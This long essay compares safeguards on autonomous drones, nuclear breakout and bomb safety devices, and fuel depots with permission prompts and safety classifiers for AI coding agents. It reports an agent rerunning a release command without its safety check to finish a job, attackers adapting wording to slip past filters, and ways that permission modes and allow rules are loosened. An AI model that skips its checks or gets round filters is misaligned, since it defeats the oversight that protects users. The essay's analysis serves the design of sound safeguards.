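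The directive mostly controls which weapons the US military may buy and field. Some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and another before use. Defensive systems such as Phalanx are exempt, and so are non-lethal ones. The directive doesn't regulate research, prototypes or experiments, so the military may build and try out a fully autonomous weapon before the first review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review.

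On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was particularly concerned about the compressed timetable.

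The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for modest changes to the definitions. In mid-August, commentary still treated the 2023 version of the policy as in force. The 90-day period ended on September 3.

A yearly review gives each administration a regular chance to relax the policy. It could also make the policy stricter, and rules on fast-moving technology probably should change more than once a decade. The first version stood for just over ten years. Under the new schedule, officials can rewrite the policy in less time than it takes to develop most of the weapons it governs. Congress could slow this down by passing a statute, which would take another vote to undo. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an attempt to legislate.

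### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test from about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found. According to the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), once the drones were switched to "Terminator mode", they cut their communications link, searched for targets with their onboard AI and attacked without any human decision.

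The drones sent back no video, so nobody could watch the attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that operators later flew other drones into the area and, according to Kokhanovskyy, found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If this is right, it is probably the first known case of fully autonomous drones killing soldiers.

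Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for this account, according to UNITED24 Media, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed them. One reason to doubt them is that a drone maker gains from a reputation for advanced technology. But the statements could also embarrass the government, which buys the country's drones, because they describe something Ukraine officially doesn't do. The claim is technically believable, since a drone that can recognise a truck and steer into it needs little else to choose which truck to hit.

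Ukraine's defense ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. If the test happened as described, a rule of this kind either didn't cover it or didn't stop it. The ministry may also think that a ban on regular use allows occasional experiments. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defense minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. The American directive has a similar gap because it doesn't regulate experiments, which in a war can kill people just as regular use can.

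Even when a person verifies the target, the check may be weak. The Tornado's crew died because operators deferred to a machine, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands even though they weren't under fire. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a faster machine, though that goes too far as a general claim.

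### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian drone attack on July 6, 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer's account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once close, it was supposed to choose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way and exploded.

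Investigators had several reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and they contained Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The module was not encrypted, so investigators could examine the stored terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that determined what it would attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals.

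Most of this account comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but apparently not of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its product. This evidence supports the claim that Russia is putting such computers in drones without antennas, but it doesn't establish what software was running on July 6.

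Both armies already used large numbers of drones with machine vision for the last part of an attack. A pilot picks a target and the drone follows it to the end, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Full autonomy mainly requires letting the software pick the target too, and the camera, computer and explosive can stay the same. So a large part of both countries' drone fleets may have a capability overhang, with full autonomy held back by poor reliability in some models and only by a decision in others. The *Small Wars Journal* article on the "Terminator" test points out that armies write rules for a weapon when they acquire it, but a software update a week later can greatly extend what it does.

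Local officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at gas stations, and a piloted drone aimed at a gas station could also have killed the three civilians. Kramer also reports an argument that weapons with AI will eventually be safer than artillery shells, which can't detect what they are about to hit. That may be true of a well-tested weapon whose makers want it to avoid civilians, but the ability to detect civilians does little to protect them when the operators choose a civilian target.

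Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the law is difficult to apply because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law generally requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to face trial if a drone kills someone while out of contact and the commander could not have foreseen it. Others reply that whoever launches a weapon is already responsible for taking precautions. That reply seems sufficient in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose the gas station. Responsibility is harder to assign for an instruction like the one near Bakhmut, to destroy whatever is in an area, especially if nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the drones detected.

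### No treaty before 2028

A treaty could make such decisions harder to reverse, but countries have not agreed to negotiate one. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

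Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Activists also blamed the United States.

Countries that oppose a treaty say that existing humanitarian law is enough, and some of their supporters add that adversaries would ignore a ban. The second argument is stronger for drones than for most weapons because violations can be hard to prove. But a treaty can still increase the consequences of violating it openly, and a country that decides to field fully autonomous weapons now breaks no agreement written specifically about them.

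### When the supplier sets the limit

A company that sells AI to an army can also write limits into the contract. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to remove these limits. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's response in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions" against a prominent American technology firm.

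In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. On surveillance, the company argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy.

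Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use the model for either purpose, but they objected to a private company having a say in the matter. They argued that laws and military policy already set the limits, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation.

The Pentagon's argument is serious. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier may change its rules for reasons unrelated to the public interest. But "any lawful use" is a broad permission, because neither Directive 3000.09 nor any treaty bans any autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon had no plans for such uses, the clause would have restricted it little for now, and removing the clause left the Pentagon's own policy as the only barrier to them. Anthropic was well placed to judge how often its model makes mistakes, but much less so to judge what a war requires.

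On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, which limits its use in military contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, while accepting the language about lawful use.

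Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under another law while it considered the case. These rulings left Anthropic partly shut out of military work and did not settle whether the government may punish a supplier for insisting on such a limit.

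The contract's great advantage as a barrier was that the Pentagon could not remove it quietly. Anthropic had to agree, and its refusal started a national argument about a clause that few people had read. But the clause covered only Anthropic's models, and a customer with several capable suppliers can get round it by signing with another, much as an attacker can switch to a less protected chatbot. The clause would also have been hard to enforce, since a supplier has a limited view of what the military does with a model on classified networks.

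### States that could build a bomb

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running example of a dangerous ability that people have chosen not to use. Researchers call a country nuclear-latent if it has the technology to build a bomb but has not built one. They usually look for plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, because making the explosive material is the hardest step. Japan, the standard example, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. About 9 tonnes are in Japan, enough for more than a thousand bombs at the 8 kilograms per bomb that the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes.

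Breakout time measures how long a country would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one. Turning that uranium into a working weapon takes longer, with estimates ranging from several months to more than a year.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep this time at about a year, for at least ten years. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, and a first bomb takes roughly 5,000 of them if the country starts from natural uranium. The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, each of which does about 0.9 units a year:

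**5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years**

Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, although only about half were running. Running all of them would have cut the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb to three and a half months. Using Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium would have cut it further, to the two or three months that American officials estimated. The agreement therefore also limited the stock to 300 kilograms, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Most of the extra centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring. Iran could have reinstalled them, but that would have taken months, and inspectors would have noticed.

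The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. From 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%, which takes nearly all the separative work needed to reach 90%. By 2024, American officials estimated breakout time at one or two weeks. US intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. Three months later, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

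Iran's case shows a weakness of the measure. Breakout time fell from a year to a week or two through a series of steps, none of which amounted to a decision to build a bomb. The bombing also shows that being close to a bomb is itself risky, since other countries may not wait to learn whether a country will build one.

### How often latent states go on to build

About a third of the countries that have had the ability to build nuclear weapons have done so. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, who published a dataset on nuclear latency in 2015, found that about thirty countries had built enrichment or reprocessing plants at some point since 1939. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

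Even that fraction probably overstates the danger of latency. Several of the ten, such as the United States and Pakistan, built their plants because they already wanted a bomb. India is a closer example of latency leading to a weapon. It opened a plutonium separation plant in the mid-1960s, as part of a programme it described as peaceful, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Statistical studies differ on how much technical ability affects whether a country pursues nuclear weapons. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that countries with more of the necessary technology and resources were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with civilian nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that a civilian programme makes a secret military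 one easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, which offsets the technical head start.

The two findings are compatible because a power reactor is a much smaller step towards a bomb than an enrichment plant is. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so neither study can be very precise. Still, the record shows that people don't always end up using a dangerous ability, since Japan has been able to build nuclear weapons for decades and hasn't done so.

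Japan's restraint rests on much more than one decision. Japan has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits inspectors, relies on an American promise of defense, and has voters who remember Hiroshima. A Japanese government that wanted a bomb would have to overcome or give up all of these. *Influence without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) argues that the ability to build a bomb can itself bring a country some influence, so a government may have good reason not to build one. A programmer annoyed by an AI system's permission prompts has no comparable reason to leave them on.

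### Time to reverse, and the chance of being seen

Nuclear policy treats a decision as a weak barrier in itself and tries to make it slow and visible to reverse. The two properties reinforce each other. Suppose that outsiders have a 5% chance each week of discovering that a country has started making material for a bomb. They would very probably find out if the work took a year, and probably wouldn't if it took two weeks:

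**1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93 and 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10**

Inspectors at a declared plant would have far more than a 5% chance of detecting a breakout each week, while a secret plant might go unnoticed for years. Iran built its Fordow enrichment site in secret, and Western governments revealed it in 2009. Breakout time is therefore most useful for plants that someone is already watching.

The same two questions can be put to the other weapons.

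| Decision | Time from decision to possible harm | When outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a Phalanx or Patriot's automatic mode | Seconds | Usually never, unless there is an accident |
| Sending out the "Terminator" drones, about 2024 | At most the time to prepare a flight | About two years later, from the maker |
| Testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | None, since the tests were attacks | Ukraine dates the tests from May; the press reported the deaths in August |
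| Rewriting Directive 3000.09 | 90 days for the text, then the time to field a weapon | Within a week |
| Making bomb material under the 2015 Iran agreement | About a year, and longer for a usable weapon | Probably within weeks at declared plants |

A barrier protects people only if reversing it takes longer than others need to notice and respond effectively. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning, but neither talks nor sanctions prevented the test. The Iran agreement was designed to leave enough time for an effective response. An automatic mode on a ship can't provide that time, so protection has to come from the crew and from the limited range of targets the weapon will fire at.

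Autonomous drones pose a greater risk than ships or nuclear programmes. Their software can be changed as quickly as a ship's mode, and they can hunt for people far from anyone who could stop them. Inspectors can't count copies of a program the way they count centrifuges or weigh uranium. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas revealed that the drones were autonomous. The quadcopters near Bakhmut reportedly had a communications link and switched it off, so an inspector who examined one before the flight might have taken it for an ordinary piloted drone.

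## How do safety engineers judge a single switch?

Countries that built nuclear weapons also had to keep them from exploding unintentionally. In 1961 a single switch prevented a hydrogen bomb from going off in an accident in North Carolina. The accident helped push American weapon designers to work out how far to rely on one switch. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots ask much the same question about valves, alarms and the people who respond to them. Both groups have rules for answering it, and many of those rules also apply to AI permission settings.

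### Goldsboro, January 24, 1961

Just after midnight, a B-52 bomber near Goldsboro lost 17 tonnes of fuel in three minutes through a leak in its right wing. It spun and broke up, and three of the eight crew died. The aircraft was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in case of a Soviet attack. It carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons, roughly 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

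Several things had to happen before a Mark 39 bomb would explode. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review of the accident from Sandia National Laboratories, the lab responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons as complete systems. The table compares the normal sequence with what happened to the bomb that came closest to detonating.

| Stage | In an attack | At Goldsboro |
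|---|---|---|
| A safety pin comes out | The crew pulls a cord from the cockpit | The twisting bomb bay pulled it |
| A generator starts the first battery and a timer | The bomb leaves the aircraft | The bomb fell out |
| Pressure switches close | The bomb loses enough height | It did |
| The timer starts the high-voltage battery | 42 seconds pass | They did |
| A switch in the nose sends the firing signal | The bomb hits the ground | It did |
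| The ready-safe switch turns to "arm" | The crew operates it from the cockpit before the drop | Nobody operated it, and it stayed at "safe" |

The bomb's parachute opened too, so it landed almost undamaged. Because the ready-safe switch was still at "safe", the firing circuit had never charged, and the signal from the nose had no effect.

The second bomb's parachute failed, and the bomb hit the ground before its timer had finished. When a recovery team dug its ready-safe switch out of the mud, the indicator pointed to "arm". Sandia found that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the electrical contacts, so the switch had never completed the circuit. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) points out that a crash could physically move the same mechanism that had kept the first bomb safe.

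In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident in a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013), Jones found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) quotes the memo's conclusion that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told a meeting in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

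In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, an engineer says some people could take a more favorable view, that the bomb "worked exactly like designed". This is true of the switch, which was meant to prevent a detonation that nobody had ordered, but not of the whole bomb, because the accident pulled out the pin, which was also a safety device.

The film also undermines confidence in the switch. It mentions thirty-odd incidents in which a ready-safe switch had operated when nobody intended it to. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but the count shows that the failure was known. A crash made it more likely, because a 28-volt current, the ordinary supply on an aircraft, was enough to turn the switch, and a bomber that is breaking up has many torn live wires.

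A few weeks later another B-52 crashed, near Yuba City in California. Its bombs had an improved switch, designed to keep the first battery from starting while the switch was set to "safe". In one bomb the battery started anyway. Investigators suspected that a short circuit had carried the current around the switch, which would mean that a safety switch can fail to protect people even when it is in the right position.

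### Why one event undid several safeguards

In 1958 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible. One reason, according to the National Security Archive, was that bombs of this kind needed "four separate control mechanisms" to operate before they would explode. That is reassuring only if different events trigger the mechanisms. At Goldsboro, the bomb's fall from an aircraft triggered most of them.

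Plummer and Greenwood (1998) explain in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that accidents often resemble the way a weapon is delivered. The generator, pressure switches, timer and nose switch were meant to make the bomb explode at the right place after a drop. These parts responded differently to a bomb in a rack and a bomb in the air, but not to a deliberate drop and an accidental one. Only the pin and the ready-safe switch depended on what the crew wanted, and the force that released the bomb also pulled the pin.

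A hypothetical calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an engineer assumes that, when a bomber breaks up, each of the six stages in the table has a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the stages were unrelated, the chance of all six would be one in a million:

**0.1⁶ = 0.000001**

But once the pin is out and the bomb is falling from a sufficient height, the next four stages follow almost automatically. Only the pin and the ready-safe switch are left to chance, so the real figure is about one in a hundred, ten thousand times higher. It is higher still if the damage that pulls the pin also tends to send stray current to the switch.

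Coding agents can have the same weakness, because a single option in Claude Code or Codex can turn off two protections that work in different ways.

### Stronglinks, weaklinks and code locks

The Pentagon kept bombers on airborne alert for seven years after Goldsboro, until a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in January 1968 and scattered radioactive material over the ice. That March, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set safety requirements for nuclear weapons, issued two numerical limits. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces them. During normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a bomb's lifetime. In any one crash, fire or other accident, it must not exceed one in a million.

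The accident record could not have shown whether a bomb met the second limit. American nuclear weapons were in 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. But even if each accident had carried a one in eleven chance of detonation, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 32 accidents. Several of the 32 weren't a fair test, because the nuclear material was stored apart from the bomb.

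Testers would need about 3 million laboratory trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a switch fails less than once in a million times. Wolfgang notes that such a test would use up far more parts than the weapons ever would. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, about 3,000 trials are enough. Designers therefore put two devices in series, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand or better. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million or less.

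These devices, called stronglinks, are rugged mechanical switches that keep energy away from the detonators until they receive a particular pattern of signals, often 24 steps long. Most allow only one attempt and lock after a wrong step. With two possible signals at each step, there are about 16.8 million patterns, but the signals in an accident aren't random. The layout of a cable, for example, can make damaged wires much more likely to produce some patterns than others. So designers also analyse each pattern to check that neither normal handling nor an accident is likely to produce it.

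According to Plummer and Greenwood, the two stronglinks usually have different mechanisms as well as different patterns, so that one flaw doesn't defeat both.

Stronglinks can still fail in a hot enough fire. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the bomb needs to explode and that fails early in an accident. It is often a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators and contains material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the arrangement to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire, where the ice cream melts before the lock gives way. The bomb therefore loses the ability to explode before the stronglink stops reliably withholding permission.

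In the first versions, the capacitor was not always next to the stronglink, so a local hot spot could damage the stronglink first. But the approach corrected a serious mistake in earlier safety studies, which had assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and disable the bomb. Later tests showed that some short circuits made a damaged weapon more dangerous. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes the current rule, which requires at least three independent safety subsystems and a design that stays safe even in unforeseen accidents.

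Code locks address the separate danger posed by people. In October 1961, a Sandia report recommended that nobody be allowed to access a nuclear weapon alone, and that weapons have coded controls against unauthorised use. Permissive action links, the locks that followed, were first developed for weapons based overseas (National Security Archive, 2022). Bombers also got an extra arming switch, placed away from the main control so that a second crew member had to confirm the order.

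These improvements reached the stockpile slowly. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers reported that they couldn't determine how unsafe the existing weapons would be in some accidents. Senior officials decided to commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no accidental detonation had ever happened. Knight Capital's old trading code likewise went nine years without causing an accident. In 1998 the oldest American weapons still had no stronglinks of this kind.

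### How a fuel depot counts its barriers

Chemical plants and fuel depots often use layer of protection analysis to judge whether two or three ordinary barriers are enough. The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, then multiplies that frequency by each barrier's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed.

Suppose a depot fills a petrol tank 100 times a year, and the operator fails to stop in time once in every 1,000 fills. An automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank would then overflow about once in a thousand years:

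**100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001 overflows a year**

The shut-off's credit is the factor by which it reduces the risk, in this case 100. Overestimating the credit can be disastrous. In December 2005 a tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed after its gauge stuck and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. The fuel vapor exploded, injuring 43 people.

British guidance issued in 2009, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, sets three conditions that a barrier must meet before it earns any credit:

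- It must be effective, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from another barrier. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, since somebody or something still has to close the valve.
- It must be independent of the other barriers and of whatever caused the problem. In the simplest form of the method, two barriers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one.
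- It must be auditable, which means that the site keeps testing it and can show that it still works. Where the barrier includes people, this requires practical exercises as well as training records.

The next table gives common planning values. The grades for automatic shut-off systems come from IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in process plants.

| Barrier | Chance that it fails when needed |
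|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 |
| Trained person responding to a clear alarm, with enough time | 1 in 10 |
| Pressure relief valve | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic shut-off, grade 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Automatic shut-off, grade 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic shut-off, grade 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The ordinary control system is the equipment and staff that run the plant from day to day. Under the fuel storage guidance, an analyst may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). This limit applies even if the site's records suggest a lower rate, unless the whole system meets the stricter standard. One reason is that staff may make small changes to ordinary hardware and software without the checks that a safety system requires.

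If part of the control system might have caused the problem, a cautious analyst gives the rest of it no credit as a barrier. An analyst can claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and only after showing that the cause and the barrier are sufficiently independent. The same limit applies to an operator who responds to an alarm through the control system. An operator who responds to a separate alarm may still count as a barrier when a gauge fails, but if the operator has already failed to stop the flow, the analyst may have to assume that the same person will also miss the alarm.

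These rules fit permission prompts closely. A prompt is part of the ordinary system for running an agent, and users often change that system without review. Adding a broad allow rule halfway through a task is the kind of small change that the cap on control systems is meant to account for. The guidance also warns against relying on circumstances that may change in normal operation, such as a tank that staff rarely fill to the top. A developer who considers an agent harmless because it usually works on test data is relying on such a circumstance.

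The condition that a barrier must be auditable is easier to meet, because a company could test its staff with harmless fake prompts, as Anthropic's research vendor did. Analysts normally expect anything they count as a separate barrier to reduce risk by a factor of at least ten. In the vendor's experiment, people reduced it by a factor of only about 1.2, and the classifier by a factor of about 9. On Anthropic's 52 real cases of overreach, the classifier reduced it by a factor of about 6.

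### Two barriers with a shared cause

Independence has a large effect on the result. Take two barriers that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared cause strikes in 1% of cases, and each barrier fails for its own reasons in another 9%:

**0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.018**

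The two barriers now fail together about 1.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as before. The effect is far larger for better barriers, as the table shows.

| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Two that each fail 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 55 |
| Three that each fail 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 93 |
| Two that each fail 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 10,000 |

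With two stronglinks, then, a shared cause behind only a tenth of failures would make a joint failure a hundred times more likely. To keep the chance of a joint failure below two in a million, designers would have to limit shared causes to about one failure in a thousand. This is a good reason to use two different mechanisms, even if building two copies of the better one would be cheaper. A third barrier also helps less than it seems to, because it doesn't remove the shared cause.

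An AI agent and the classifier that checks it may both fail because they lack the same information. This was the main problem in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A second classifier with the same information would probably have missed many of the same actions, even if its design were very different.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands, so it is possible to check whether these two barriers are independent. Anthropic reports enough of the results to fill in the whole table.

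| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about the same share of the 116 that it missed:

**116 × 143 ÷ 1,053 ≈ 16**

They refused 6. If the two were independent, a result this low would occur well under 1% of the time, so it probably isn't due to chance. People were worst at catching the commands that most needed a second check.

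The overlap made only a modest practical difference, mainly because the testers caught so little. The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the commands. Adding an independent tester as a second check would have lowered that to 9.5%, while the actual testers lowered it to 10.4%. More attentive testers would have helped far more than more independent ones. The overlap could matter much more for a team that reads carefully. Reviewers who stop 90% of dangerous commands add much less protection if the 10% they miss are mostly commands the classifier also misses.

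The mix of commands may explain the overlap. Suppose that 200 of the commands were hard to recognise as dangerous, and that the classifier missed half of these while people refused 3%. Of the other 853, the classifier missed 16 and people refused 16%. Even if the two made unrelated mistakes within each group, people would still catch only about 6 of the classifier's 116 misses:

**100 × 0.03 + 16 × 0.16 ≈ 6**

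These groups are invented, but commands do differ in how hard they are to judge. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a game in which players approved or refused an agent's requests. Players disagreed far more about some requests than others. One involved reading a shell configuration file, which is dangerous if the user stores passwords there and less so otherwise, and the command doesn't show whether they do.

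If the mix is the explanation, the testers and the classifier may reason differently but still find the same commands difficult. The combined miss rate is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Replacing the classifier with a differently trained one may do little if the danger isn't visible in the command, but showing both the testers and the classifier what the command would do might help.

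Tiredness is a less likely explanation. Testers refused fewer commands late in a session, but the classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout, so its misses probably weren't concentrated when testers were tired.

The overlap may still be larger in everyday use than in the experiment, because the testers weren't relying on the classifier. A developer who knows that a classifier has passed a command may read it less carefully. Under the fuel storage guidance, analysts should look for this problem in depots, where an operator may come to depend on software that was only supposed to assist.

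### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can rely on this arithmetic only if the failure rate stays roughly the same from the test to the emergency. A valve wears out slowly, so depot staff who test it every year will have a fair idea of how often it sticks. Even then, according to the guidance, manufacturers' figures may come from ideal conditions, and performance on a real site can be considerably worse.

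A classifier's miss rate is much less stable. It depends heavily on what the classifier has to stop, and it can change suddenly when the developer updates the agent or the classifier. Anthropic's update after Apollo Research's attacks fixed many misses but introduced a few new ones, so a repair can make earlier test results wrong about both what the classifier catches and what it misses.

Attackers change the calculation further because they can learn from failed attempts, whereas an overfilling tank puts much the same demand on its shut-off valve each time. If a filter misses one kind of request in a thousand, an attacker who finds that kind may get past the filter nearly every time. With two filters, the attacker can look for wording that gets past both, which in effect creates a shared cause of failure that no test of accidental failures would have found.

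The comparison works better for mistakes by agents with no hostile intent, but these agents adapt too. In Anthropic's log, an agent trying to finish its job reran a release command without its safety check. This looks more like an attacker's second attempt than a sticking valve. An analyst who treated each attempt as an unrelated demand would underestimate the risk.

Weapon designers can also rely on the physical properties of materials, which software developers mostly cannot. A weaklink depends on a material's melting point, which stays the same whatever caused the fire. Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident, so the design has to be safe without anyone predicting the accident in detail. A classifier has to recognise each dangerous action, so its failure rate on a new kind of action is unknown until somebody tests it.

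## What makes such a barrier harder to remove, and what does it cost?

No software barrier is as dependable as a weaklink's melting point, but some require less foresight from their designers than a classifier does and take more than a keystroke to remove. The cheapest and weakest option is to guard the permission switch. An organisation can also limit what the agent can reach, or use a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

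### Guarding the switch

Claude Code already limits who can loosen its settings. A shared project can set most starting modes, but not auto mode or bypass mode. Otherwise, anyone who published code could switch off approvals for the people who downloaded it. Asking Claude in conversation to change the mode doesn't work either.

Employers can go further with managed settings, but making Manual the starting mode for a whole company doesn't stop anyone from leaving it. Where auto mode is available, the permission prompt for a shell command includes an option to approve the command and switch modes. Administrators must use a separate setting to remove auto mode.

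Ask rules are a useful compromise. Even in bypass mode, the harness prompts for approval of any command that matches one, so a company could let developers switch off most approvals and still require a person's consent before each software release. But the rule checks the text of the command, so a script that starts a release may not match it.

Requiring a second person to approve each change protects against one careless or dishonest user, which is also why nuclear weapons have code locks and two-person controls. But the second person has to look. Two reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, making unrelated mistakes, would still approve about three quarters of dangerous requests:

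**0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.75**

People would probably read requests more carefully if they saw only a few a month. The software also has to enforce the rule. Otherwise someone can bypass it, as happened with Grok's prompt in May 2025.

A delay before a permission change takes effect helps against impatience. A developer who is tired of prompts in the afternoon gains little from a change that takes effect the next morning. Colleagues have the night to object, but only if they hear about the change, so a delay needs a log of every change and an alarm that a particular person has to answer. Knight Capital's e-mails did no good because nobody read them. Delays also get in the way of urgent repairs, and if a company adds an emergency override for those, it has another switch to guard.

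Making permissions expire automatically limits how long an agent can run without approvals, and causes little inconvenience. Suppose a developer needs bypass mode for one hour a week but forgets to turn it off, and nobody notices for another 16 working hours. The agent then runs without approvals for 17 hours of a 40-hour week instead of one. Claude Code's command-line option for bypass mode covers only the session it starts, but an allow rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it.

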